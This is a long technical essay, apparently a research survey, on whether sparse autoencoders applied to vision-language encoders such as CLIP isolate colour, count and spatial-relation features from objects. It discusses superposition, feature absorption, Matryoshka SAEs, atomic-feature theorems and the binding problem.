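# Whether sparse autoencoders separate colour, count and spatial relation from objects in vision-language models

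## What it would mean to separate an attribute from its object

A vision-language model is a neural network that relates images and text. Some of these models score how well a caption fits a picture, and others answer questions about a picture in writing. Both kinds turn the picture into vectors, which are long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that helps people interpret these vectors by rewriting each one as a short list of active units from a very large set. People label a unit by looking at the images that activate it most. If those images all show red things, the obvious label is "red".

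Labelling an SAE feature "red" can suggest that the model represents redness separately from red objects. That claim can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is often poor evidence for another. Distinguishing them requires some knowledge of where the SAE's input vectors come from and what the SAE does to them.

### From an image to vectors

The vision encoder turns an image into vectors. It is usually a vision transformer, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). It cuts an image of H by W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches, each P pixels on a side. A 336-by-336 image with 14-pixel patches gives 576 patches. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector of fixed length (1,024 numbers in the "Large" version), and the encoder adds a learned position vector to mark the patch's place in the sequence. It also puts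 an extra vector at the front, often written [CLS], which belongs to no patch. In every layer after that, each vector draws on all the others through self-attention. The encoder outputs N patch tokens and one summary token for the whole image.

The position vectors start with no information about two-dimensional layout. With 24 patches to a row, patch 25 is directly below patch 1, but the encoder has to learn this from data, along with every other spatial relation.

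Models differ in which of these vectors they go on to use. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained together. Training compares every image vector in a batch with every caption vector by cosine similarity, raising the score for true pairs and lowering it for the rest. Each image has one vector, which comes from the summary token in the vision-transformer versions. CLIP's score can therefore reflect only the information about the image that this vector contains.

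*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes how LLaVA instead takes the token vectors from a CLIP encoder, projects them into the space a language model uses for words, and feeds them in alongside the words of the question. The language model therefore receives hundreds of vectors for one picture, each with its own position.

In LLaVA, the tokens at a cup's location can encode its colour, while CLIP encodes the colours of all the objects in a single vector. The distinction is not sharp, because self-attention mixes the patch tokens before they leave the encoder. Cui, Prakash and Messica (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, found that the encoder spreads information about the layout of objects over all the visual tokens, including those of the background.

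### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The case for SAEs rests on the hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out, that a network represents each feature (roughly, a property of the input) as a direction in the space of activations. Under this hypothesis, when several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly the feature is active.

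A space of n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store many more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. This causes some interference, meaning that one active feature looks like faint activity in others. Superposition works well when features are sparse, because features that are rarely active are rarely active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

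Superposition would explain why single neurons so often make no sense. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* gives the example of a neuron that fires for both cellphones and rulers. An SAE is an attempt to undo the packing. It takes an activation vector **v** of length d and computes

$$\phi(\mathbf v)=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(\mathbf v-\mathbf b)\big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf v}=W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}\,\phi(\mathbf v)+\mathbf b .$$

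The left-hand equation is the encoder. Its output φ(**v**) has many more entries than **v**, and each entry is the activation of one unit, or latent. The function σ sets most of them to zero. The right-hand equation is the decoder, which rebuilds the vector by adding up one direction per active latent. The full set of directions is the SAE's dictionary. In the simplest version, σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative values by zero, and training minimises

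$$\mathcal L(\mathbf v)=\lVert \mathbf v-\hat{\mathbf v}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,\lVert \phi(\mathbf v)\rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activation, and λ sets its weight. TopK SAEs instead enforce sparsity directly by keeping the K largest activations and setting the rest to zero. The BatchTopK variant applies the same limit on average across a batch, so a complicated image can have more than K active latents. Matryoshka SAEs require the first m latents to reconstruct the vector on their own for several values of m, which pushes the early latents towards content that helps with many images.

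*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports SAEs on the Large version of CLIP's encoder with up to 64 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions. The layer has 1,024 dimensions, so the largest SAE has 65,536 latents, with a budget of K = 20.

The loss has no term for objects or attributes. The dictionary can therefore contain a latent for "red" or latents for "red car" and "red apple", and training settles on whichever reconstructs the vectors with the lower loss.

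The usual evidence that latents are interpretable does not show that they separate attributes from objects either. The same study scores a latent by how similar its activating images are to one another, according to a separate image encoder, and human raters agreed with the score in 79% of comparisons. The top-scoring latents fired for things like close-ups of koalas. A latent for red would fire for strawberries and fire engines, which have little else in common, so it would probably score low. A dictionary containing only object latents could score very well.

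### Attributes, object kinds and relations

In *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects* (1982, reprinted in 2012), the psychologists Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt use "dimension" for a set of mutually exclusive states, such as colour, and "feature" for a particular value on a dimension, such as red. Here, an attribute is a feature that many kinds of object can have. An object kind is a category such as car, cup or dog, and a conjunction is an attribute and an object kind combined in a single object, such as a red car.

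The line between attribute and kind is partly a choice. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an object as a distinct set of features, often including location to distinguish two objects that otherwise match. It notes that "human" can be a feature in one analysis and an object in another. Many experiments use toy scenes of coloured shapes, where shape stands in for object kind. In "red square", red is the attribute and the square is the object that has it. These scenes are convenient because an experimenter can pair every colour with every shape equally often. Photographs lack this balance because bananas, for example, are mostly yellow, so a latent that fires for yellow things in photographs may be responding in large part to bananas.

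Colour, count and spatial relation also differ in logical form, which changes what "separate from the object" could mean for each.

Colour is a property of a single object. "The cup is red" has the form Red(x), and whether it is true doesn't depend on what else is on the table.

Count is a property of a set of objects rather than of any single object in it. A latent for "three" that is independent of the object would have to fire for three dogs and for three cups, without being a latent for "crowded picture". If a picture contains three cups and two spoons, latents for "three" and "two" should both be active, and something else has to indicate which number goes with the cups.

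"Left of" relates two objects in a particular order. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) illustrates the problem of order with a duck perched on a capybara. Adding the duck and capybara vectors gives the same result when the capybara is perched on the duck, because a sum has no order. A separate latent for "on top of" does not by itself distinguish the two scenes, since it is active in both. A latent for "left of" alone would also carry almost no information, because it would fire for nearly every picture of two objects side by side without showing which one is on the left. It is also easily confused with a latent for "in the left half of the frame", which, like colour, is a property of a single object. The two can be told apart by moving both objects into the right half of the frame, where one is still left of the other but neither is in the left half.

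### Three questions and a swap pair

Suppose somebody reports that an SAE has separated colour from objects. The report could be an answer to any of three questions.

One question is whether the dictionary contains an attribute latent, a unit that responds to red. The evidence has to concern the latents themselves. It is not enough that a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations, can predict whether an image contains red. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) explains why with an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, in which each of the sixteen combinations of four colours and four shapes has its own unit. A linear probe for "red" works perfectly on this code because it can add up the four units for red shapes, even though the code has no unit for red itself.

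Another question is whether a colour's latent is independent of the object, meaning that the same latent represents the colour on every object and its activation stays the same when only the object changes. A latent whose top images are all red may still fail to activate on red sofas. Or the dictionary may split red into one latent for red fruit and another for red vehicles, each of which would pass for "red" if only a few top images were checked. Testing for independence means varying the object and the colour one at a time, with the other held fixed.

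The remaining question is about binding: when a scene holds several objects, does the code show which of them is red? This one concerns all the active latents together, and no amount of work on a single latent can answer it. The test is a swap pair, two scenes with the same colours and the same shapes in different pairings. One scene has a red square and a blue circle, and the other has a blue square and a red circle. Three idealised codes, in which a latent is either on or off, treat the pair like this:

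| Code | Red square, blue circle | Blue square, red circle |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute latents, one list for the image | red, blue, square, circle | red, blue, square, circle |
| Conjunction latents, one list for the image | red square, blue circle | blue square, red circle |
| Attribute latents, one list for each place | left: red, square; right: blue, circle | left: blue, square; right: red, circle |

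The code in the top row has a latent for red that is equally active whether the square or the circle is red. This latent fully meets the standards of existence and independence. But the code is the same for two different scenes, so no method, however powerful, can recover from it which shape was red.

Conjunction latents give the two scenes different codes, but there is no latent for red, so the question of its independence does not arise. Olah notes that conjunction units also let a later unit pick out black circles and white triangles, while leaving out white circles and black triangles, with a simple weighted sum. No weighted sum of separate colour and shape units can do that. However, conjunction codes need more units. Four colours and four shapes take sixteen conjunction units but only eight separate ones, and the gap widens with every further attribute.

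The representation in the bottom row captures everything, provided that each place holds only its own object. Patch tokens seem suited to this, unlike a single summary vector. How closely trained encoders meet this condition has to be tested, because their patch tokens mix information from different patches.

Real activations vary in strength, so the test needs more care than the table suggests. If the square is much bigger than the circle, strong activations for "red" and "square" reveal that the square is red, even in the top row. A careful swap pair therefore uses shapes of equal size. The same design works for count, by comparing three cups and two spoons with two cups and three spoons, and for relations, by exchanging the two objects.

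Huang and colleagues distinguish a scene's feature code, which lists the features present anywhere in it, from its object code, which lists the objects present. The object code determines the feature code, but the reverse does not hold, because the two scenes of a swap pair have the same feature code and different object codes. If both scenes are equally likely, identifying the scene takes one bit of information, and the feature code provides none of it.

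### The binding problem

This difficulty is much older than SAEs, and neuroscientists and psychologists call it the binding problem. The best-known evidence that it affects people comes from Treisman and Schmidt's experiments. In a later account, *Visual Coding of Features and Objects*, Treisman describes showing people coloured letters and two digits for about a fifth of a second. They had to report the digits first, then any coloured letters they had seen. On about a third of trials they reported a letter in the colour of a different letter, nearly as often as they got a combination right. Treisman called these errors illusory conjunctions. According to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, they were more common than reports of a letter or colour that had not been in the display, and people were as confident in them as in their correct answers, which suggests that they were not merely guessing.

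Another of Treisman's experiments bears on existence without binding. People looked for an orange letter or an H among red O's and blue X's, and reported which target was present and where it was. When their reported location was more than one square off, they still identified the target correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Treisman's explanation, feature-integration theory, is that early vision registers separate features across the whole scene at once, and focused attention then combines the features at one location at a time.

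*Demystifying visual awareness* disputes this explanation, objecting that the experimenters adjusted the display time until the task was hard enough to produce errors, and that anyone doing several things at once in a hurry will make the most obvious mistakes. This objection concerns the role of attention, not the observation that people can get both the colours and the letters right but pair them wrongly. Brain damage can cause the same error without time pressure. Reynolds and Desimone (1999), in *The Role of Neural Mechanisms of Attention in Solving the Binding Problem*, describe a patient, R. M., with damage to both parietal lobes, who mismatched the colours and identities of two letters even after looking for up to ten seconds.

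Reynolds and Desimone's account of the cause closely matches the top row of the table. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to a bar's orientation whatever its colour, and others to its colour whatever its orientation. When two bars lie in a region covered by one neuron of each kind, both neurons fire, but their firing doesn't show whether the two features belong to the same bar. Neurons that each covered only a tiny region might avoid the problem, but the regions grow from one stage of visual processing to the next, and so does the number of wrong pairings to rule out. A summary token is the extreme case, since it covers the whole image.

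Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, trace the binding problem back to Frank Rosenblatt, who described a simple form of it in 1961. They divide the problem into separating the input into objects, keeping information about each object distinct, and using the objects in further inference. They blame it for much of the gap between neural networks and people in generalising to new situations. Haputhanthri and Campbell (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, connect it with the persistent errors that vision-language models make on scenes with several objects.

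Greff and colleagues give the example of a network with separate units for colour and shape, which responds to a red apple and a green pear exactly as it would to a green apple and a red pear. They call this the "superposition catastrophe", a term from the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg. It happens when several objects use the same features at the same time, even if every feature has its own unit. Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" for a different problem, in which a network has more features than dimensions. An SAE addresses this second problem. Even if it did so perfectly, and its latents stood for single attributes and kinds, its output for either pair of fruit would be "red, green, apple, pear".

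## Whether sparsity favours attributes or attribute-object combinations

Suppose a vision encoder has one direction for each of 8 colours and one for each of 8 shapes, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. It represents a coloured shape by adding the two directions, so a red square is **c** + **s**, where **c** is the direction for red and **s** the direction for square. If SAEs ever find attributes, an SAE trained on these vectors should find these 16. Whether it does depends on its dictionary size and how its training enforces sparsity.

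### Eight colours and eight shapes

Two dictionaries each reconstruct all these vectors exactly. The attribute dictionary has 16 directions and uses 2 active latents per object. The conjunction dictionary has 64 directions, one for each combination, and uses 1 active latent per object.

Decoder directions normally have to be of length 1. Without that constraint an SAE could cut its L1 penalty for nothing, by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. The "red square" direction is therefore (**c** + **s**)/√2, and its latent has to fire at √2:

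$$\mathbf c+\mathbf s \;=\; 1\cdot\mathbf c+1\cdot\mathbf s \quad(\text{L1 cost }2)\qquad\qquad \mathbf c+\mathbf s \;=\; \sqrt2\cdot\frac{\mathbf c+\mathbf s}{\sqrt2}\quad(\text{L1 cost }\approx 1.41)$$

Attribute latents and combination latents both reconstruct the input perfectly, but the combination latents incur a sparsity penalty about 29% lower. An SAE with room for 64 latents therefore lowers its loss by learning combinations and having no separate latent for red. Leask and colleagues illustrate a smaller case with three colours and three shapes, which an SAE could represent with either six attribute latents or nine combination latents such as "blue square".

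This saving requires more latents, however. A dictionary of 16 latents can hold all the attributes or a quarter of the combinations. If it holds combinations but lacks "red square", the best it can do with two latents is to use one for another red shape and one for a square of another colour, which recovers half of the vector's squared length. A small dictionary therefore does better with attributes, at least when all 64 combinations are about equally common. In photographs, some combinations are more common than others, and even a small SAE might do well to use a latent for yellow bananas. A medium-sized dictionary will probably learn a mixture. Once it has the 16 attributes, a seventeenth latent saves the most if it represents the most frequent combination.

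TopK SAEs do not penalise activation size and only limit the number of active latents. With K = 2 and one object per vector, both dictionaries reconstruct every vector perfectly, so the training objective favours neither. With K = 1, the conjunction dictionary is still perfect, but the attribute dictionary loses half of every vector. In a real SAE the limit covers everything in the image. At K = 20, ten objects with one latent each for colour and kind would use all 20 latents and leave none for the background. Each latent saved by a conjunction can reduce the error elsewhere, so TopK favours conjunctions, as the L1 penalty does, when the limit is tight, but not when it is loose. Under BatchTopK, a latent saved on one image can be used for another in the batch, so the limit is less likely to be loose.

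### Are the conjunctions a mistake?

An SAE is trained only on vectors, which don't always determine which features are the true ones. For example, red and green could point in opposite directions along the horizontal axis of a two-dimensional space, and square and circle in opposite directions along the vertical axis. If an object's colour and shape always have equal strength, every vector lies on a diagonal. Four colour-shape features along the diagonals would produce exactly the same data. An SAE that learns the diagonals has therefore found all the structure in the data, and it seems unfair to penalise it for missing the original axes when the data could have come from either set of features.

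That defence fails if the two strengths vary independently, because the vectors then fill a whole square. But the L1 penalty still favours the diagonals. For strengths a and b, the penalty is a + b with the attribute dictionary and √2 times the larger strength with the diagonal one. If both strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, these penalties average 1 and about 0.94. Small SAEs trained on data like this mostly learn the diagonals.

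Sparsity favours attributes more when they sometimes occur alone. A lone colour of strength a has a sparsity penalty of a in the attribute dictionary and √2·a in the diagonal one. By these averages, the attribute dictionary has the lower penalty once a little over a fifth of the vectors hold a single attribute. Training follows this only loosely, and some SAEs still learn combinations when three-quarters of the vectors hold a single attribute. It's also unclear how often an image encoder would produce such vectors. Patch tokens might, since a patch in the middle of a red wall has a colour and no outline, but a summary token for a photograph of a red chair always has both.

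The encoder itself may also store combinations. Olah describes free combination and superposition as competing uses of the same space, since *m* binary units can hold only about *m* features that combine freely but exponentially many that never occur together. If an encoder has its own direction for "red square", a conjunction latent represents it correctly. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same point about merged latents in general in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Calling a merged latent an error requires evidence about the model, which a good reconstruction does not provide.

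The limited evidence from trained networks comes mostly from language models. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of an SAE for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The second SAE had 2,304 latents, used about four of them per direction, and explained 55% of the variance. It split a latent for Einstein into pieces such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Given descriptions of a latent's pieces, another language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. So large dictionaries seem to contain compounds. But Shi and colleagues point out that the second SAE only decomposes decoder weights and doesn't test activations or interventions, so it doesn't show that GPT-2 itself uses the pieces.

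### Splitting and absorption

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) call the "red square" effect "feature composition". They distinguish it from two other ways an SAE can use fewer active latents, both of which could affect colours.

In feature splitting, several specific latents replace a general one. A small SAE might have a latent for red, while a larger one has latents for scarlet, crimson and brick red but none for red in general. The direction for red is still a component of all three. Splitting need not reflect anything in the data. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues with points drawn from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. For a wide range of penalty weights, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined reconstruction and sparsity loss than the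 best dictionary of two latents.

Absorption is harder to notice, because the general latent survives with gaps. Suppose that fire engines are always red. The SAE can add the red direction to its "fire engine" latent and leave the "red" latent off whenever a fire engine appears. This is the saving from 2 to 1.41 again, applied to a single kind of object. Shi and colleagues set out a version of the argument with a dial δ that runs from 0 (separate latents) to 1 (full absorption). If *p* is the probability of a fire engine and *q* that of any other red thing, the expected L1 penalty is

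$$p\,(2-\delta)+q .$$

Reconstruction is exact at every degree of absorption, and the penalty falls steadily as the "red" latent activates less on fire engines. The formula lets decoder directions grow longer than 1. With unit-length directions, the penalty for a fully absorbed fire engine is 1.41 instead of 1, which is still less than the 2 without absorption. This shows that absorption lowers the penalty within one family of dictionaries, but it doesn't prove that the best dictionary overall has absorption.

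Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), who named the effect in *A is for Absorption*, produced it in a toy setting with four features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When they made one feature fire only in the presence of another, the latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was active, and the specific latent's direction became the sum of the two feature directions. The first result suggests that SAEs can separate attributes, but the setup favoured this outcome because the features could occur alone and the SAE had no spare latents for combinations.

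The same team found a clear case of absorption in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. One latent looked like a fairly accurate detector for words starting with S (an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect), but it did not fire on the word "short". A separate latent for "short" fired instead. Its direction overlapped only slightly with the "starts with S" direction, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Switching this latent off sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but the effect vanished when the team removed the S component from the latent's direction. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. Shi and colleagues cite average absorption rates of up to about 35%, which rise with dictionary size and sparsity, though these rates depend on thresholds set by hand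 and cover only first-letter spelling.

An image SAE could easily have a "red" latent with the same flaw, which fails to activate on strawberries because a "strawberry" latent has absorbed their colour. In photographs, the kind of object often nearly determines its colour. It does not in balanced scenes of coloured blocks, where composition is the more likely distortion. Finding no distortion in block scenes would therefore be weak evidence against absorption in photographs.

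Matryoshka SAEs, which require the first few latents to reconstruct the vector without the rest, work against both absorption and composition. If the first 16 latents have to reconstruct all 64 coloured shapes, they reconstruct them best by representing attributes. The "red" latent then has to stay on when a later "red square" latent fires, because the reconstruction from the first 16 would otherwise lose the colour. In a toy hierarchy, Bussmann and colleagues found that general latents stayed on alongside specific ones, whereas a standard SAE of the same size absorbed them. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs also showed less absorption and less composition, though their reconstruction was slightly worse. *Tree SAE* (2026) confirms the lower composition rate for Matryoshka SAEs and reports a rate nearly as low for its own tree-shaped design.

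*C$^{2}$R* (2026) attributes feature splitting to L1 and TopK scoring each input separately, so that they cannot distinguish a whole feature from a split one. It adds a penalty, computed across inputs, for spreading one concept over several latents. According to Shi and colleagues, nested training supplies a hierarchy in advance. Neither remedy shows that the model uses the resulting features.

### The argument that attributes win

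The calculation so far suggests that larger dictionaries tend towards attribute-object combinations. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue nearly the opposite. They imagine somebody who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree" to describe both with one word. To describe a tree on its own, the speaker then needs a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk, and so has gained nothing over having "tree" and "sidewalk".

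Their formal version assumes that a model builds each representation from M directions, the atoms, with at most K of them active on any input. The directions must also be different enough for the activations to be recoverable from the sum. The uniqueness theorem compares this dictionary with any other that meets the same standard and describes every input exactly. If the activations are rich enough, then:

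- no other dictionary can have a smaller limit on active latents than K;
- a dictionary with fewer than M directions must allow at least 2K active latents;
- a dictionary with the same M and the same K is the original one, up to the order of its latents.

The proof is correct and has a computer-checked version. Yet the 64 conjunctions describe every coloured shape with one active latent, while the attributes need two, which the first item seems to forbid. The richness condition resolves this apparent conflict. It requires that, for each set of K atoms, the activation patterns that use only those atoms do not fit into a finite number of smaller subspaces.

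For red and square, K is 2 and the patterns are points in a plane. When strengths are fixed, a red square always gives the point (1, 1), which lies on one line through the origin, so the condition fails. It still fails if both strengths rise and fall together, because the points stay on that line. If the strengths can vary independently, for example 0.9 for red and 0.4 for square, the patterns spread over a region of the plane, which no finite set of lines can cover. A "red square" latent can't represent (0.9, 0.4) alone, since that point isn't a multiple of (1, 1). It needs a second latent, so it no longer uses fewer latents than separate ones for red and square. Adding more "red square" latents with other proportions doesn't solve this, because there are infinitely many proportions.

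Read strictly, the theorem's condition applies to every pair of atoms, including red and blue with no shape, a pattern that single coloured objects never produce. The theorem therefore doesn't quite cover this example, even with varying strengths, although the argument about the red-square plane still holds.

The other catch, which matters more in practice, is that the theorem counts active latents, while the L1 penalty adds up their activations. A dictionary of 80 latents, one for each of the 64 combinations and 16 attributes, can use "red square" for the strength the two attributes share and add the rest of the stronger attribute with its own latent. This takes two latents, as in the attribute dictionary, but reduces the L1 penalty from the sum of the two strengths to the larger plus 0.41 times the smaller. The table compares the options for independent strengths distributed uniformly between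 0 and 1, leaving out the decoder's constant term.

| Strengths | Measure, per object | 16 attributes | Best option with conjunctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | L1 cost | 2 | 1.41 (64 latents) |
| Fixed at 1 | Squared error, K = 1 | 1 | 0 (64 latents) |
| Fixed at 1 | Squared error, K = 2 | 0 | 0 (64 latents) |
| Independent | Average L1 cost | 1 | 0.80 (80 latents) |
| Independent | Average squared error, K = 1 | 0.17 | 0.08 (64 latents) or 0.03 (80 latents) |
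| Independent | Average squared error, K = 2 | 0 | 0.06 (64 latents) or 0 (80 latents) |

When attributes and objects vary in strength independently, TopK favours attributes if K is large enough, because 16 latents can then do what would otherwise take 80. If K is too small, TopK still favours combinations. An L1 penalty also still favours combinations, but their advantage falls from 29% to about 20%.

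### From the theorem to trained SAEs

No real SAE is likely to have a latent for every atom, so Peng and colleagues prove a second result, the recovery principle, for dictionaries that are too small. Let *p* be the share of inputs on which an atom is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the *m* most common. Any dictionary of size *m* whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible recovers every atom for which

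$$p \;\ge\; C\,T(m),$$

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on *m*. The allowed number of active latents must match the true K. Each atom must also appear without any given other atom reasonably often, and strengths must spread over their whole range, which again rules out fixed strengths. Larger SAEs should then recover a growing list of atoms, starting with the most common. If red is an atom, it should come early, since so many images contain something red.

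The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, for instance, the dictionary must be four times larger to double the guaranteed number of atoms. In simulations, the SAEs recovered far more atoms than guaranteed. Another theorem extends the principle to features in a hierarchy, such as red and scarlet, and implies that a large enough SAE should have latents for both.

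Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two large embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. They trained TopK SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 90 million texts. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance.

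The hierarchy results are the most relevant to splitting. In the smallest SAE, one latent caught almost all words beginning with "a". With 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent caught only 24% of the words beginning with "ab" and 39% of those beginning with "as", and separate latents for "ab" and "as" included part of the "a" direction. With 131,072 latents, a general "a" latent returned and caught at least 93% of the words in each of the four groups tested. If colour followed the same pattern, a "red" latent would appear in a small dictionary, split into "scarlet" and "crimson" in a larger one, and return once the dictionary had room for all three.

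The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs more active latents. This fits the table, where too small a K favours combinations. It also fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's conclusion, reported by Shi and colleagues, that many commonly used SAEs allow too few active latents. A failure to find attribute latents may therefore be due more to an SAE setting than to the encoder.

These tests are good evidence that SAEs find something stable, but a stable latent need not be an atom. A very common combination could also turn up in every SAE, and "sidewalktree" would pass the first two tests if trees and sidewalks appeared together throughout the data. Another limitation is that the training inputs were texts. However, small groups of latents that covered the range of colours written as hex codes (the six-digit codes that web pages use) also responded to those colours in ordinary text and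 in pictures. This suggests that these colour latents don't depend on the medium, but tests on labelled images are needed to find out whether they depend on the object.

### What generalisation requires of the encoder

All of this takes for granted that an encoder adds up separate colour and shape vectors. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, give a reason to expect it. An encoder meets only a small fraction of all possible combinations in training, and a simple classifier on top of it should still recognise the rest. With 8 colours and 8 shapes, suppose the classifier has seen a red square, red in the other 7 shapes, and squares in the other 7 colours. That makes 15 combinations out of 64. If colour and shape add up, these fix all the others:

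$$\text{blue circle}=\text{blue square}+\text{red circle}-\text{red square}.$$

An encoder that represents each combination as a sum of concept vectors needs only *n·k* vectors to produce all *nᵏ* combinations of *k* concepts with *n* values each. If it instead gave every combination an unrelated vector, the vector for a blue square would not help predict the vector for a blue circle. The colour and shape directions should also be at right angles, because otherwise changing the shape would shift the colour score.

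Uselis and colleagues prove that both properties are necessary when each concept has two values and the classifier is linear and trained by gradient descent. The classifier must also label every combination correctly, and give the same probabilities, whichever permitted subset it was trained on. They call the requirement of equal probabilities an idealisation, but the proof depends on it. When they drop it, they can construct representations that linear probes classify perfectly but that are far from a sum of parts. Accurate probes for colour and shape therefore don't establish that an encoder represents them as a sum.

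To see how close real encoders come, they used image sets that vary one object's properties systematically, including dSprites (simple shapes, here in 10 colours) and MPI3D (photographs of real objects in 6 colours and 6 shapes). The encoders were CLIP, SigLIP (a similar model with a different training loss) and DINO, which learns from images without captions. They estimated the vector for, say, red by averaging over all images with a red object, then measured how much of the variation between images a sum of such vectors explains. Before measuring this, they kept only the directions used by the probes and evened out their variance, so that a few strong directions couldn't inflate the result.

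The sums explained 40 to 60% of the variance, compared with 12 to 42% for the random baseline. Directions for different concepts had an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 0 means a right angle, compared with 0.32 in an untrained encoder. Encoders with more additive representations also classified unseen combinations more accurately. Additivity probably helps these models classify such combinations, though the evidence is only a correlation and the sums leave about half of the variance unexplained.

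Even if an encoder scored perfectly, its SAE might not find the attributes. In the ideal that Uselis and colleagues describe, red contributes exactly the same vector to every red object, so strengths are fixed, the richness condition fails, and a large SAE gains the most from learning combinations. An encoder could keep colour and shape perfectly separate while its SAE has a latent for red squares and none for red. Real encoders fall short of this ideal, and what their SAEs learn may depend on what makes up the unexplained half. If part of it is independent variation in how strongly the encoder represents colour and shape, that variation would help a TopK SAE find the attributes.

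## Why a sum of attributes does not say which object has which

Adding up separate colour and shape vectors helps an encoder with combinations it never met in training. It causes trouble as soon as an image contains two objects. Let **r**, **b**, **s** and **c** be the directions for red, blue, square and circle, and suppose that an image's vector is the sum of its objects' vectors. The two scenes of the swap pair then have the same vector:

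$$\underbrace{(\mathbf r+\mathbf s)}_{\text{red square}}+\underbrace{(\mathbf b+\mathbf c)}_{\text{blue circle}}\;=\;\underbrace{(\mathbf b+\mathbf s)}_{\text{blue square}}+\underbrace{(\mathbf r+\mathbf c)}_{\text{red circle}} .$$

An SAE computes its code from this vector alone, so it must produce the same code for both scenes. A larger dictionary, a different sparsity penalty or better training data can't change that, and no probe on this vector can tell the scenes apart. Scaling the vector to length 1, as CLIP does before comparing it with a caption, doesn't help either.

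The sum loses more information as the number of objects grows. Five different colours and five different shapes can be paired in 120 ways across five objects, and every pairing gives the same sum, so about 6.9 bits are needed to identify the correct one.

The two sums in a swap pair differ only if one shape is more prominent than the other. If the square has weight α and the circle has weight β, the difference is (α − β)(**r** − **b**).

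Count behaves a little differently. In *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience*, Gayler points out that adding a "star" vector to itself doubles its length but does not mark two separate stars. Three cups and two spoons would therefore give three times "cup" plus two times "spoon", which differs from the sum for two cups and three spoons. But larger cups could have the same effect as more cups, and after scaling to length 1, six cups and four spoons give the same vector as three cups and two spoons. If the encoder instead adds separate directions for "three" and "two", the swapped scenes again have the same sum.

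### A false alarm from a conjunction latent

Since sparsity often favours conjunctions, an SAE might well learn a "red square" latent from such vectors. Suppose this latent adds the activations along **r** and **s** and fires when the total exceeds 1.5. With directions at right angles and every object at strength 1, it behaves like this:

| Scene | Red | Square | Total | Latent fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
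| Red square | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| Red circle | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| Blue square | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| Red square, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| Red circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes, wrongly |
| Red circle, red triangle | 2 | 0 | 2 | yes, wrongly |

The latent is perfect on single objects, so anyone who tested it only on those would call it a red-square detector. Negative weights for blue and circle would stop it from firing on the red circle beside the blue square, but also on the red square beside the blue circle. Changing the threshold doesn't help either, because both two-object scenes give the same total. If every vector has length 1, that total is 1, compared with 1.41 for a lone red square. A threshold below 1 still gives the false positive, and one above 1 misses the red square whenever a blue circle is next to it.

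A conjunction latent can therefore distinguish a swap pair only if the encoder's vector for a red square contains something besides **r** + **s**.

### Ways to keep the pairing

The most direct remedy is for the encoder to give each combination of attributes its own direction. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Binding via Reconstruction Clustering*, point out that this requires extra features and generalises poorly to new objects. A network trained only on squares and triangles can represent the position of a circle if it has separate features for "top" and "bottom", but not if its features are for "square at the top" and "triangle at the top".

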